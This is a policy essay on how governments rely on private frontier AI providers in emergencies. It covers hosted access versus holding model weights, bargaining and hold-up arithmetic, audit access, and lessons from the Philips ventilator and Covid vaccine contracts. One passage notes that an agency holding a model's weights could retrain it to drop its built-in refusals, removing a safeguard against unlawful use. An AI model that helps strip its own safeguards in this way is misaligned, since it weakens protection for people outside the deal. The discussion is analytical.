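# Government dependence on private AI in emergencies: bargaining power and audit access

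## What it means to depend on a private AI provider in an emergency

A government depends on a private AI provider when one of its agencies cannot do part of its work, or cannot do it in time, without a model that a company owns and can withhold, limit or change. For example, suppose criminals break into the networks of a country's hospitals and electricity companies through a previously unknown software flaw. The national cyber agency uses a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) to read the source code of the affected programs, find the flaw, look for the same mistake elsewhere and draft repairs. Only one company offers a model that can do this in hours, and the model runs on that company's computers. If the service stops on the third day, the agency still has its analysts and older tools, but unrepaired systems accumulate faster than the analysts can fix them.

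The case is hypothetical, but agencies already do work of this kind. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that by July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks, was running Anthropic's AI model Mythos over federal code to find flaws before spies and criminals did. In Britain, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre had teams from nine public organisations scan the government's published code with frontier models. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that they produced 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in usage charges over a month. That is about £32 a finding, before staff time, and departments already knew of some of the weaknesses.

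The British pilot also weakens the example. Its organisers concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. So a company that looks like the only possible supplier may not be, at least for that job. Fewer models can do harder jobs. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both of those OpenAI models broke through it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did not.

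### Weights, computers and contract terms

Training an AI model produces its model weights, a very large set of numbers stored in files. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, suitable software and their own machines with the right chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The machines are hard to obtain, though. A frontier model typically needs several specialised chips working together to answer one request, and a whole department's use takes many copies of the model running at once.

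Most customers have hosted access to a model and never receive its weights. The model runs on computers that belong to the provider or its partner, usually a cloud company, and either can change the service or cut it off remotely. A cloud company may set aside a secure region for government data, but the access is still hosted because someone outside the government controls whether the service runs.

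The alternative is to run a copy of the model on machines that the government controls. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has moved partway towards this. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks at two security levels. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 6 holds information up to secret; Impact Level 7 is higher. In the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, officials promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning that the department could switch suppliers. They did not state who would hold the weights, run the machines or be able to change a model once it was in place, and those details decide how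 independent the department will be of its suppliers.

A government can also install an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Nobody can withdraw that copy, but it will be somewhat less capable than the best closed models. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. AISI added that it was not predicting whether open models would match the more recent jumps in capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

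Contracts also bind the customer to a usage policy, which sets out what it may not do with a model. Providers back the policy with technical safeguards, training the model to refuse some requests and running filters that block others. AISI switched the cyber safeguards off for its December tests and cautioned that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public deployment. An agency that buys ordinary access in the middle of an attack could find that the model refuses the work it needs, since looking for a flaw to repair involves much the same requests as looking for one to exploit. To get around this, OpenAI takes applications from "trusted defenders" for *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it introduced in November 2026, and decides who qualifies.

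### How far governments already rely on frontier models

The Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, in December 2025. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, and that they were using "homebrew, bespoke models" from the department's own laboratories.

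A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher number from the department's top AI official. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal, so the two counts clash. The 1.7 million was probably stale: Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, had already reported it on 1 September, just as ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal. (Anthropic's Claude is absent after a dispute over permitted uses.)

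These figures measure habit more than dependence. Most of the department's work is unclassified and routine, such as personnel matters, logistics and contracting, and if the portal went down for a day people would write their own memos. Agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task largely by itself, are a better sign of reliance, because whoever swaps the underlying model has to check that they still work. Staff deployed hundreds of thousands of them in the portal's first five months, by the War Department's count. A stronger sign is that the National Security Agency was using Mythos in April 2026 while the Pentagon was trying to cut off its maker, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

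US civilian agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most were still pilots or at an earlier stage, and NASA added some 400, largely by counting research it had previously left out. The spread of chatbots is firmer evidence of adoption, since more than three quarters of the large agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an audit for Congress, reports that generative uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 between 2023 and 2024, while AI uses of all kinds roughly doubled.

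*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) explains that governments funded earlier military technologies for their own needs, whereas commercial industry funds and develops most AI, mainly for civilian uses. A defence ministry that loses its AI supplier therefore has no government-owned design to hand to another manufacturer.

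### Four ways supply can fail

**The company refuses or limits a use.** A company that hosts the model can do this in minutes by closing an account or tightening a filter, and it may have decent reasons. It can't remotely shut off a copy on a disconnected government network, but training may have built refusals into the weights, the contract still binds the agency, and the company can withhold repairs and new versions. An agency that holds the weights could retrain the model to drop its refusals, if the contract allows that and the agency has people who can do it. Installing the model on a government network therefore prevents a sudden cut-off but doesn't settle the disagreement. Officials seldom mention that it also removes a safeguard if the company's refusal was the only thing preventing an unlawful use.

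**The company changes or retires the model.** A new version can be better on average but worse at the one task an agency has tested, and retiring a model forces the agency to switch on the provider's schedule. Installing the model on the agency's own network removes nearly all of this risk, because the files don't change unless someone alters them. But the installed model becomes outdated as attackers keep upgrading. An agency that had installed GPT-5.6 Sol without a way to update it would have a model that failed a test its successors passed. The agency therefore needs a right to updates as well as a copy of the model.

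Computing capacity can run short in a large attack, because the agency, the hospitals, the banks and the security firms that protect them all need it at once, perhaps from the same provider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that Harper covered, "We don't have the capacity", and said the same of industry as a whole. The British pilot's low price is a poor guide to the cost of emergency use, because it covered a month of unhurried scanning on ordinary days. If the agency installs the model on its own hardware, it no longer competes with other customers for capacity, but it can use only the chips it already has, and it must pay for them through the quiet months to have them in an emergency.

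A government can cut off access to an AI provider. For a buyer abroad, this would probably be an order from the provider's home state forbidding the company to serve foreigners. A copy already installed on the buyer's own computers would keep running, but updates and engineers might stop coming, and the home state could press the company to demand the copy back. A government can also cut off its own agencies. In February 2026, President Trump directed US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. An installed copy doesn't help against such an order, because the order binds the user.

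### What counts as an emergency

In law, an emergency begins when an official declares one, which gives the government special powers. A US president can declare a national emergency under a 1976 law, for example, and the health secretary can declare a public health emergency. In practice, an emergency is any situation that leaves too little time to find another supplier. Legal and practical emergencies often don't coincide, because an attack can do its damage before anyone signs a declaration, and a declaration can stay in force for years after the danger has passed.

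OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's portal. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes its launch on 31 August. More than six months passed between the announcement and the launch, although the work was unclassified and both sides wanted the deal. Officials would move faster in a crisis, so the interval is a poor forecast, but it suggests that a second supplier is of little help unless the agency has connected it beforehand. Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, seems to think similarly. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny spoke of seeking out companies that are "model agnostic", whose products can work with more than one developer's model.

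Governments faced the same shortage of time with vaccines and medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, and three instruments from that period are relevant to AI.

- An advance purchase agreement is a contract to buy a product before it exists or before regulators approve it, often with part of the money at the buyer's risk. Governments signed such agreements with vaccine makers in 2020, and a counterpart for AI would reserve computing capacity and settle the terms of use before an attack.
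- The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a US law of 1950 that lets the president put government orders first, allocate goods, fund capacity and collect information from industry. A company that receives a rated order under the act must fill it ahead of its other customers' orders.
- A compulsory licence is a state's permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, for payment. It suits a drug, whose patent has to describe the invention, better than a model, whose weights are a trade secret: valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret.

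### Why audit belongs to the subject

Agencies acting in haste skip steps that would later let others judge their decisions. US procurement law allows an agency to skip open competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency". Officials who negotiate under time pressure keep fewer notes, and review comes afterwards or not at all. Secrecy then suits both parties because it protects the company's trade secrets and prices, as well as the officials' operations and sometimes their reputations. The company may use the agency's dependence to dictate public decisions, or the agency may use the emergency to escape legal limits, and from outside both abuses can look like honest improvisation. To tell these apart, an independent body needs audit access, meaning the right and the practical ability to see contracts, logs, model versions and test results. It needs the model versions because a provider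 can change a hosted model overnight, and an auditor may then be unable to reproduce the answer on which an official acted.

The US government's record of its own AI use is incomplete even in ordinary times. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), let agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form, on the ground that listing every instance was impracticable. The national tally leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so none of GenAI.mil's users appear in it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that agencies report on themselves, some offices are unsure what to include, and some entries lack the identifiers needed to follow a use from year to year.

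Record-keeping has a similar gap. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports new guidance under which agencies must work out which AI material to preserve, with no "one size fits all" rule. That is sensible for everyday drafting, since agencies don't need to archive every reworded e-mail. But in the hospital attack, the log of what the model proposed and what an analyst accepted might be the only evidence of why the agency took a ward's systems offline.

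Congress has begun to ask about classified uses of AI. In a letter dated 2 July 2026 about the eight companies' agreements, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pressed the Department of Defense on misuse of the tools and what the department tells Congress and the public about their use.

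## Measuring the government's bargaining power before the crisis

What a government pays for AI in an emergency, and on what conditions, depends largely on what it could do if the talks failed. An official can estimate that in a quiet month with a list and some arithmetic. Most of the inputs will be guesses, but even a rough figure shows where the agency is weak while there is still time to fix it. The list covers four things:

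- The tasks that need the model. In the hospital attack, searching code for further copies of a known flaw probably needs no particular company's model, since the British pilot found that many models do this about equally well. Working out how an intruder got through a well-defended network might. An agency that enters "cyber defence" as a single task will exaggerate its dependence.
- The next best supplier for each task. This could be a rival company, an open-weight model on the agency's own machines, or analysts with older tools.
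- The time and cost of switching. Someone has to get security approval for the new model, connect it to the data and check that the agency's agents still work on it. Switching over for a day as a drill gives a better figure than anybody's estimate.
- Everyone who can stop the service: the provider, its cloud host, and any government with authority over them or over the agency. Two suppliers in the same cloud can fail together, in which case the second isn't much of a fallback.

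A fallback is what a side would have if negotiations failed, and the list lets the agency estimate the value of its own. In an invented example, access to the best model during an attack is worth $1,000m to the government in damage avoided. A second company's model would do nine-tenths as well ($900m), but the days lost in switching would cost $100m and the second company would charge $100m, so the fallback would be worth $700m. If nobody had connected the second model beforehand and the delay cost $500m, the fallback would be worth only $300m.

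### Hold-up

Those figures get worse as an agency comes to rely on one supplier. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier demands better terms once the buyer depends on it. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) recounts, Oliver Williamson emphasised the problem in his 1975 and 1985 work. Some investments are worth much less in any other use, so whoever makes one has a weaker position when the parties later bargain over matters the contract left out.

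Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract that covers the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine can deliver high-ash coal and charge heavily for anything better, because hauling coal from another mine would be very expensive for the plant.

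An agency that builds its procedures and agents around one company's model is in the plant's position. Its contract may promise access without specifying how fast the model must respond when every hospital and bank is also using it, or which security requests the filters will block. The provider decides whatever the contract does not specify. Hart calls this power residual control and argues that ownership consists of having it.

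Williamson was mostly concerned with wasteful haggling after an investment is made. Sanford Grossman, Hart and John Moore, in papers of 1986 and 1990, assumed that this haggling goes smoothly and argued that the harm comes earlier, because a buyer who expects to be exploited invests too little. The plant, for example, might build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport every year. Both problems seem likely here. Haggling on the third day of an attack delays help for the hospitals, and an agency that expects to have little bargaining power with the provider may put off building the model into its work and so be less ready for the attack.

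A company that depends on a mine can end the hold-up by buying it. The closest equivalent for a government is to keep a copy of the model's weights on its own machines, but Hart gives two reasons for caution. First, a mine manager who becomes an employee gains less from a good idea and so has less reason to look for one. Similarly, a developer that expects the state to take its models might spend less on the next one. Second, buying the mine helps little if the manager is indispensable, and a developer is partly indispensable while the agency relies on it for updates.

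### Splitting the gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting where two bargainers will settle. For each possible deal, the rule multiplies one side's gain over its fallback by the other's, and it predicts the deal with the largest product. If the two sides are bargaining over money and each values every dollar alike, each gets its fallback plus half of the remaining gain. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gave the rule a firmer basis by modelling two sides who take turns making offers. It showed that when the pressure to settle is slight, the outcome comes close to Nash's.

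As a formula:

price = ½ × (value to government − government's fallback + provider's cost + provider's fallback)

If access is worth $1,000m to the government and costs the provider $100m, the two sides have a gain of $900m to share. If neither has a fallback, each gets $450m and the price is $550m.

If the government could turn to a second supplier that would leave it $700m better off, only $200m of the gain would remain to be split. The government would get the $700m plus half of the remainder, $100m, so the price would fall to $200m. Every $2m added to the government's fallback takes $1m off the price, so the second supplier saves $350m even if the agency never uses it. The agency can cite that saving if the budget office asks why it is paying for two suppliers.

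Suppose that the government has no second supplier but can issue a legal order to supply, for example under the Defense Production Act. The order has an even chance of surviving in court, costs the government $200m in delay and pays the company $150m. If it survives, the government is left with $650m (1,000 − 200 − 150) and the company with $50m (150 − 100). If it fails, both get nothing. On average, the fallbacks are worth $325m to the government and $25m to the company. A deal is worth $900m in total (1,000 − 100), which leaves $550m to split equally, so the government ends up with $600m and the price is $400m. If the delay cost $600m instead, the price would rise to $500m.

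Or the two sides could have agreed on $250m before the attack, leaving nothing to bargain over afterwards. A company might accept this because, beforehand, it is one of several bidders and doesn't know that the government will need it.

The arithmetic overstates the government's bargaining power in one respect. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish between kinds of fallback. The price moves in the way just described when a fallback is what a side has during the talks, or what it would be left with if an outside event ended them. An option that a side can take only by walking out has no effect unless it is worth more than what that side would get by staying. If it is, that side gets exactly what the option is worth and the other side gets the rest. This is because a threat to leave for something worse is not credible.

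A government with no other fallback would get $450m by staying in the talks. If it has a second supplier worth $700m, it gets $700m and pays $300m, compared with $200m under the simpler rule. A second supplier worth $400m would not change the price, and neither would the legal order, worth $325m on average, because the company could treat the order as a bluff and hold out for $550m. The order lowers the price to $400m only if there is a real chance that the talks will collapse and the order will follow.

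| Government's position | Fallbacks: government, provider | Price by the half-and-half rule | Price if the fallback requires walking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | $0, $0 | $550m | $550m |
| Second supplier | $700m, $0 | $200m | $300m |
| Legal order | $325m, $25m | $400m | $550m |
| Price fixed beforehand | none needed | $250m | $250m |

So a second model that is already connected and doing part of the work during the talks is worth more than one the agency could buy. The half-and-half split is an assumption. Where delay is the main pressure to settle, Binmore and colleagues show that the more patient side gets the larger share, and a government in the middle of an attack has very little patience. If delay reduces the deal's value three times as fast for the government as for the provider, the government gets a quarter of the $900m and pays $775m.

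### Why audit rights drop out of the deal

The same arithmetic applies to other terms of the contract. Suppose an outside auditor wants to read the logs of what the model did, and providing them would cost the company $80m in staff, secure storage and exposed trade secrets. The officials negotiating the contract value log access at $60m. Including it would shrink the total gain from $900m to $880m and leave each side $10m worse off by its own estimate, so the two sides will drop it. If the public, which takes no part in the negotiation, values the logs at $150m, it loses something worth $70m more than it would have cost to provide.

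A government with more bargaining power could get the logs, but its negotiators would prefer another $80m off the price, because they value log access at only $60m. More bargaining power would therefore lower the price without changing the terms on log access. Some officials may put a negative value on the logs, since the logs would also record their own mistakes.

A rule that the negotiators can't waive changes the result. If a statute forbade the contract without log access, then in the case with no fallbacks the price would rise from $550m to $620m. Oversight would cost the officials $70m, but the public would get log access, which it values at $150m. The same reasoning applies to a limit on use that protects people outside the negotiation. If the officials will pay more to remove the limit than the company would lose by giving it up, the two will trade it away if the law lets them.

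### Where the arithmetic stops working

Nash assumed that the bargainers were "highly rational" and "equal in bargaining skill". Binmore and colleagues say that such theory is at most background for anyone writing a manual on practical bargaining. Four things in particular limit the theory's use here.

Repeated dealings can restrain both sides. A provider that hopes to sell to the state for twenty years may not exploit a short emergency, and a state that pushes a supplier too hard may attract fewer bidders next time. Reputation often has the same effect, since a company that triples its price while hospitals are down could lose more in other business than it gains. It is harder to tell whether politics strengthens or weakens the government's position. Ministers spend public money and may prefer a quick announcement to a low price.

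The formula's most serious limit is that it does not apply when a supplier refuses to sell its AI for a particular use at any price, because there is no gain to split. The government can then find another supplier, do without, or try to compel the supplier. It should also ask whether the refusal is right, which it cannot learn by estimating its fallback.

### The Philips ventilators

The US government's purchase of ventilators from the Dutch company Philips is a good test because officials had agreed on a low price years in advance but still paid a high one.

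The government's first attempt to stockpile a cheap portable ventilator had already failed. ProPublica's *Taxpayers Paid Millions to Design a Low-Cost Ventilator for a Pandemic* describes how a preparedness office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began looking for one in 2008 and got only a couple of bids. A small Californian firm won the $6.4m contract in 2010, but a larger company, Covidien, bought the firm in 2012. A former official said Covidien kept raising problems and demanding more money. The office added almost $2m, but Covidien still abandoned the project. Covidien's present owner says the prototype could not have met the government's specifications or price.

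HHS signed a contract with Philips in September 2014 to develop a ventilator. The main account of what followed is *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), a staff report from the Democratic-controlled House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy. Philips received about $14m for development, and HHS got an option to buy 10,000 ventilators at $3,280 each. Philips fell behind, and officials extended the development deadline once under President Obama and three times under President Trump. HHS ordered the 10,000 in September 2019, but none had arrived when the pandemic began.

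On 21 January 2020, the day the US reported its first case, Philips offered to speed up deliveries. HHS took six weeks to reply. Philips then proposed a contract change that it said would help, and HHS agreed the next day. Officials asked only afterwards how much time the change would save. Philips could not commit to any, and HHS signed anyway. HHS kept its price of $3,280, but the change removed every delivery date before September 2022. An AI contract that fixed the price of access without reserving any computing capacity would have the same weakness, because the government would have an agreed price but no guarantee of supply when it needed it.

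On 24 March, Philips offered 43,000 EV300 ventilators at $15,000 each. With accessories, the total was $646,683,750. The contract HHS awarded on 7 April was for exactly the same amount. ProPublica's *A Company Promised Cheap Ventilators to the Government, Never Delivered* reported that delivery was much faster.

| | Order of September 2019 | Same order after the March 2020 change | New contract, April 2020 |
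|---|---|---|---|
| Price each | $3,280 | $3,280 | $15,000 |
| Quantity | 10,000 | 10,000 | 43,000 |
| First machines due | 2,500 by June 2020 | none before September 2022 | 2,500 by end of May 2020 |
| Last machines due | June 2021 | September 2022 | December 2020 |

The subcommittee's staff found no sign that the White House team, led by the trade adviser Peter Navarro, had made a counter-offer or asked what the machines cost to produce. Trump had invoked the Defense Production Act six days before Philips made its offer, but the negotiators didn't use it to press for a lower price. Navarro also promised to pay half the money in advance, but HHS's contracting staff cut that to 10%. The subcommittee's staff judged the EV300 "functionally identical" to the $3,280 machine and put the overpayment at up to $504m, or $11,720 extra for each of 43,000 machines.

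Philips (2020) rejected the conclusions. It said that the EV300 with its stand and accessories had a list price of over $21,000, and that the $15,000 price was a discount that included part of the cost of rushed delivery. It described the 2014 agreement as chiefly a research contract, with a one-time option on 10,000 machines at well below commercial prices, and denied raising prices to profit from the crisis. Its spokesman had earlier told ProPublica that the cheap version had never been mass-produced and would need slow trial runs. Republicans on the committee defended the purchase on grounds of speed. James Comer and Michael Cloud wrote, "We needed ventilators and we needed them quickly," as Siegel reported for ABC News.

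Philips has a point about the $3,280. The subcommittee cites a clause that let the government "add or delete products" as needed, but it is far from obvious that this would have obliged Philips to make another 43,000 machines at that price, so the $504m is better read as an upper limit. The prices other buyers paid are a fairer comparison. Between December 2019 and May 2020, 92 other American purchasers ordered 5,339 EV300s, and none paid more than HHS. A Florida buyer paid $10,400 each for 155, and at that price the 43,000 would have cost about $198m less. Even that estimate may be somewhat high, since the other buyers may not have had the same accessories and weren't asking Philips to expand its factories. Still, it's hard to see why by far the largest customer should pay the highest price.

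This was only partly hold-up, because HHS had alternatives even though ventilators were scarce and time was short. According to Philips (2020), HHS's contracts that April with several manufacturers were for more than 187,000 ventilators by the end of the year. The negotiators had rival suppliers, a legal power to compel and an older contract with Philips, but the documents show that they used none of these against the company. The arithmetic assumes that each side knows its fallback and uses it. An official who fills in the list gains nothing if someone more senior negotiates the deal by telephone without using it.

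HHS cancelled the last 30,700 ventilators at the end of August 2020, after Philips had delivered 12,300. HHS overpaid by about $144m on those 12,300, by the measure of the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy. The subcommittee (2020) wrote to HHS that the cancellation had saved more than $400m, and asked whether Philips would get a settlement that reduced the saving. ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Backing Out of a $647 Million Ventilator Deal* reports that Philips, HHS and the White House all declined to say.

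The public learned most of this indirectly. In March 2020, HHS and Philips both refused to give ProPublica the 2014 contract, citing proprietary information. ProPublica's reporting prompted the subcommittee's inquiry, which obtained thousands of pages, although Philips refused to hand over its foreign sales figures. The department's inspector general later audited the five largest ventilator contracts, worth about $2.4bn. HHS OIG's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements* reports that the office in charge had not always monitored its contractors properly or recorded contract data accurately, so it could not determine whether it had spent the money reasonably.

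## Buying access in advance

HHS fixed the price of its ventilators years before it needed them, but then gave up the agreed delivery dates. Governments that wanted Covid vaccines in 2020 had a harder problem, because the vaccines did not exist yet and most vaccines in early development fail. They used advance purchase agreements. *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), by the European Court of Auditors, describes the EU's agreements in detail. Between August 2020 and November 2021, the European Commission signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers on behalf of the 27 member states, for up to 4.6 billion doses at an expected cost of about €71bn. It signed eight of them before regulators had cleared the vaccine.

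### What the vaccine contracts promised

The EU took on part of the risk of failure by paying manufacturers before they had anything to sell. These down payments had passed €2.55bn by the end of 2021, under 4% of the expected total. If regulators authorised a vaccine, the payment counted towards the price of the doses; otherwise, the EU might not get all of it back. CureVac, a German company with a contract for up to 405 million doses, gave up on its candidate in 2021. The EU received no doses under that contract, and the auditors counted the down payment as a cost.

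Nearly half of the 4.6 billion doses were options, which gave the EU the right to buy more without requiring it to. The contract with Sanofi and GSK consisted entirely of options. The companies received a down payment, and no member state had to buy any of the 300 million doses. The right to buy was limited, however, because the Commission's negotiators had to go back and settle conditions before using an option.

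Delivery terms were the weakest part of the early contracts. Most of the schedules were provisional, and four of the 11 contracts explicitly freed the company from liability for lateness. The companies owed "best reasonable efforts", which AstraZeneca's contract, published by the Commission with deletions in January 2021, defined as what a company of similar size and resources would do, given the urgency. A court could eventually apply that standard, but it didn't give health ministers delivery dates they could plan clinics around. None of the eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave the EU priority if world demand exceeded supply.

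The EU kept its ordinary liability law, under which a person harmed by a defective product can sue the maker. But if the claim succeeded, the member state that had given the vaccine would pay the compensation and the company's legal costs, except in cases such as gross negligence or a breach of manufacturing standards. The companies had pressed for immunity from such suits, which they have in the United States.

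The doses cost about €15 each on average, though the Commission kept most individual prices secret. Four of the later contracts included a discount for late delivery, and five of the 11 let the Commission cancel orders or end the contract if doses came too late. The tender specifications also let the Commission drop a company that could not produce a minimum number of doses, but three contracts set no deadline for reaching that number. Cancelling helps a buyer only if it can get vaccine from somebody else, and the EU had few other suppliers to turn to.

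### Operation Warp Speed and the European purchases

The US started earlier, with more legal power and closer supervision of the factories. Its programme, Operation Warp Speed, brought together staff from the defence and health departments. The European Court of Auditors compared it with the EU's joint purchases and Britain's own purchases.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of organised buying | 18 June 2020 | 17 April 2020 | 15 May 2020 |
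| Doses secured | up to 4.6bn by end of 2021 | 417m by September 2021 | 1.7bn by September 2021 |
| Manufacturers | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Spending | about €71bn, or €15 a dose | about £10 a dose | at least $28.2bn, or about $17 a dose |
| Priority over other buyers | none explicit in the eight advance agreements | in four of the first five contracts | government priority ratings for all six manufacturers |

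Differences in timing and staffing are more informative about who negotiated best than average prices, because each government bought a different mix of vaccines. The American and British teams included specialists in supply chains. The Commission launched the process without considering which skills its negotiators needed. Its negotiators settled price, volume and liability in informal talks without examining how the companies would make the vaccine, and then gave the companies ten days to submit formal tenders. Production capacity accounted for about 40% of the marks. All six companies that signed in 2020 got at least half marks on every criterion, but the marks did not reliably predict which companies would deliver. The US, by contrast, had officials working inside the manufacturers' plants under five of its six agreements.

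It is hard to say how much the EU's late start slowed its vaccinations. The EU vaccinated more slowly than the US or Britain in the first half of 2021, which the auditors attributed partly to late deliveries, but it had fully vaccinated 80% of its adults by the end of the year. The US could also use the Defense Production Act to give its suppliers' orders priority, a power the EU would not have gained by starting earlier.

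The EU got better terms as its alternatives improved. By 2021 several vaccines worked, and the Commission knew which companies delivered on time. It obtained firmer delivery schedules and, in two contracts, penalties to back its priority from 2022 onward.

### AstraZeneca and Emergent

On 4 December 2020, AstraZeneca told the Commission that it would miss its deliveries for the first quarter of 2021. It delivered 30 million doses in that quarter instead of 120 million. The contract contained no explicit remedy, so the Commission sued under Belgian law in March for late delivery and again in April for faster delivery and compensation.

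In June, the Brussels Court of First Instance ruled that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached the contract. The company had chosen not to supply the EU from two of its plants, one in the Netherlands and one in Oxford, and so had given Britain priority. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, up to €500m. AstraZeneca presented the ruling as a success. It calculated that the order required 80.2 million doses in total since the start of the contract, of which it had already delivered more than 70 million. The two sides agreed a new schedule in September 2021, and the Commission dropped its claims for compensation.

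So even a vague promise was enforceable, but the judgment came about six months after the company's warning. A remedy that slow would be of very little use in a cyber attack. Britain had no penalties for lateness in any of its first five contracts, yet it fared better in the shortage because it was ahead in the queue. This suggests that an agency with limited bargaining power should negotiate for priority before penalties.

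The American failure was different, because the government had paid for priority and got it. In June 2020, HHS placed an order worth about $628m with Emergent BioSolutions, mostly to reserve manufacturing capacity at the company's Baltimore plant, which made the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. That month, a manufacturing expert on Operation Warp Speed warned that the plant didn't have enough trained staff and would need close monitoring.

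News broke in March 2021 that ingredients of the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped for months after federal inspectors found dirty conditions and poor training. A May 2022 staff report by Democrats on two House committees estimated that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had to be destroyed. HHS and Emergent ended the contract in November 2021, and the company gave up about $180m it had still expected to receive. HHS had reserved a building and its equipment, which did not guarantee usable vaccine.

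### What earlier capacity would have been worth

Some economists think governments still bought far too little vaccine capacity. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (*Science*, 2021) that the capacity then in place, enough for 3 billion courses a year, was worth $17.4 trillion to the world in deaths and economic losses avoided, or about $5,800 a course. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have added benefits of $576 to $989 a course, depending on how soon it was ready, while governments were paying $6 to $40 a course.

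A manufacturer earns only the price of a dose, while most of the benefit of getting that dose earlier goes to other people. A manufacturer left to itself will therefore build a plant that is too small. Paying by the dose only partly fixes this, because a company can fill an order for 100 million doses slowly from a small plant. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommended that contracts specify capacity, or at least delivery dates.

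These figures depend on estimates of what each month of the pandemic cost, and on whether manufacturers could have found the raw materials to expand. Even so, the estimate for extra capacity would have to be wrong by a factor of 14 or more before the investment's costs exceeded its benefits. The figures don't apply to AI, because nobody has comparable estimates of the harm that a frontier model would prevent. But the argument about who gains still applies, since an AI provider that sells access by usage has little reason to keep chips free for an emergency that may never come, however much that would be worth to hospitals.

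### What US agencies can already get from AI companies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the federal government, spent much of 2026 writing standard terms for AI. It published its first draft in March, as GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under that draft, a contractor would grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its system. (The breadth of the permitted uses was contentious in itself, and the Pentagon had a similar fight.)

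The licence was weaker than the word "irrevocable" suggests. It lasted only as long as the contract, and the company kept its base models. The government would have used the system through "agreed-upon methods", usually hosted access. A company that cut off access would have breached its contract, as AstraZeneca did, but nothing would have physically stopped it. The draft did not guarantee capacity. The parties could also revise the licence paragraph whenever an agency placed an order, so an official in a hurry could have traded it away.

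Companies objected anyway. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Palantir, warned that vendors might have to build separate versions of their products for the government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*. BSA (2026), a software trade body, asked GSA to expand contractors' intellectual property rights and warned that the terms would impede agencies' access to low-cost commercial products. Palantir called for GSA to withdraw the rule, as Will (2026) recounts in *'Hallelujah'*. The objection about separate versions has some merit, because a company that sells one product to everyone can keep improving it cheaply. But an agency preparing for emergencies may want a separate version, and would then have to decide how much to pay for it.

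In June, GSA conceded a narrower licence in a revised draft that limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

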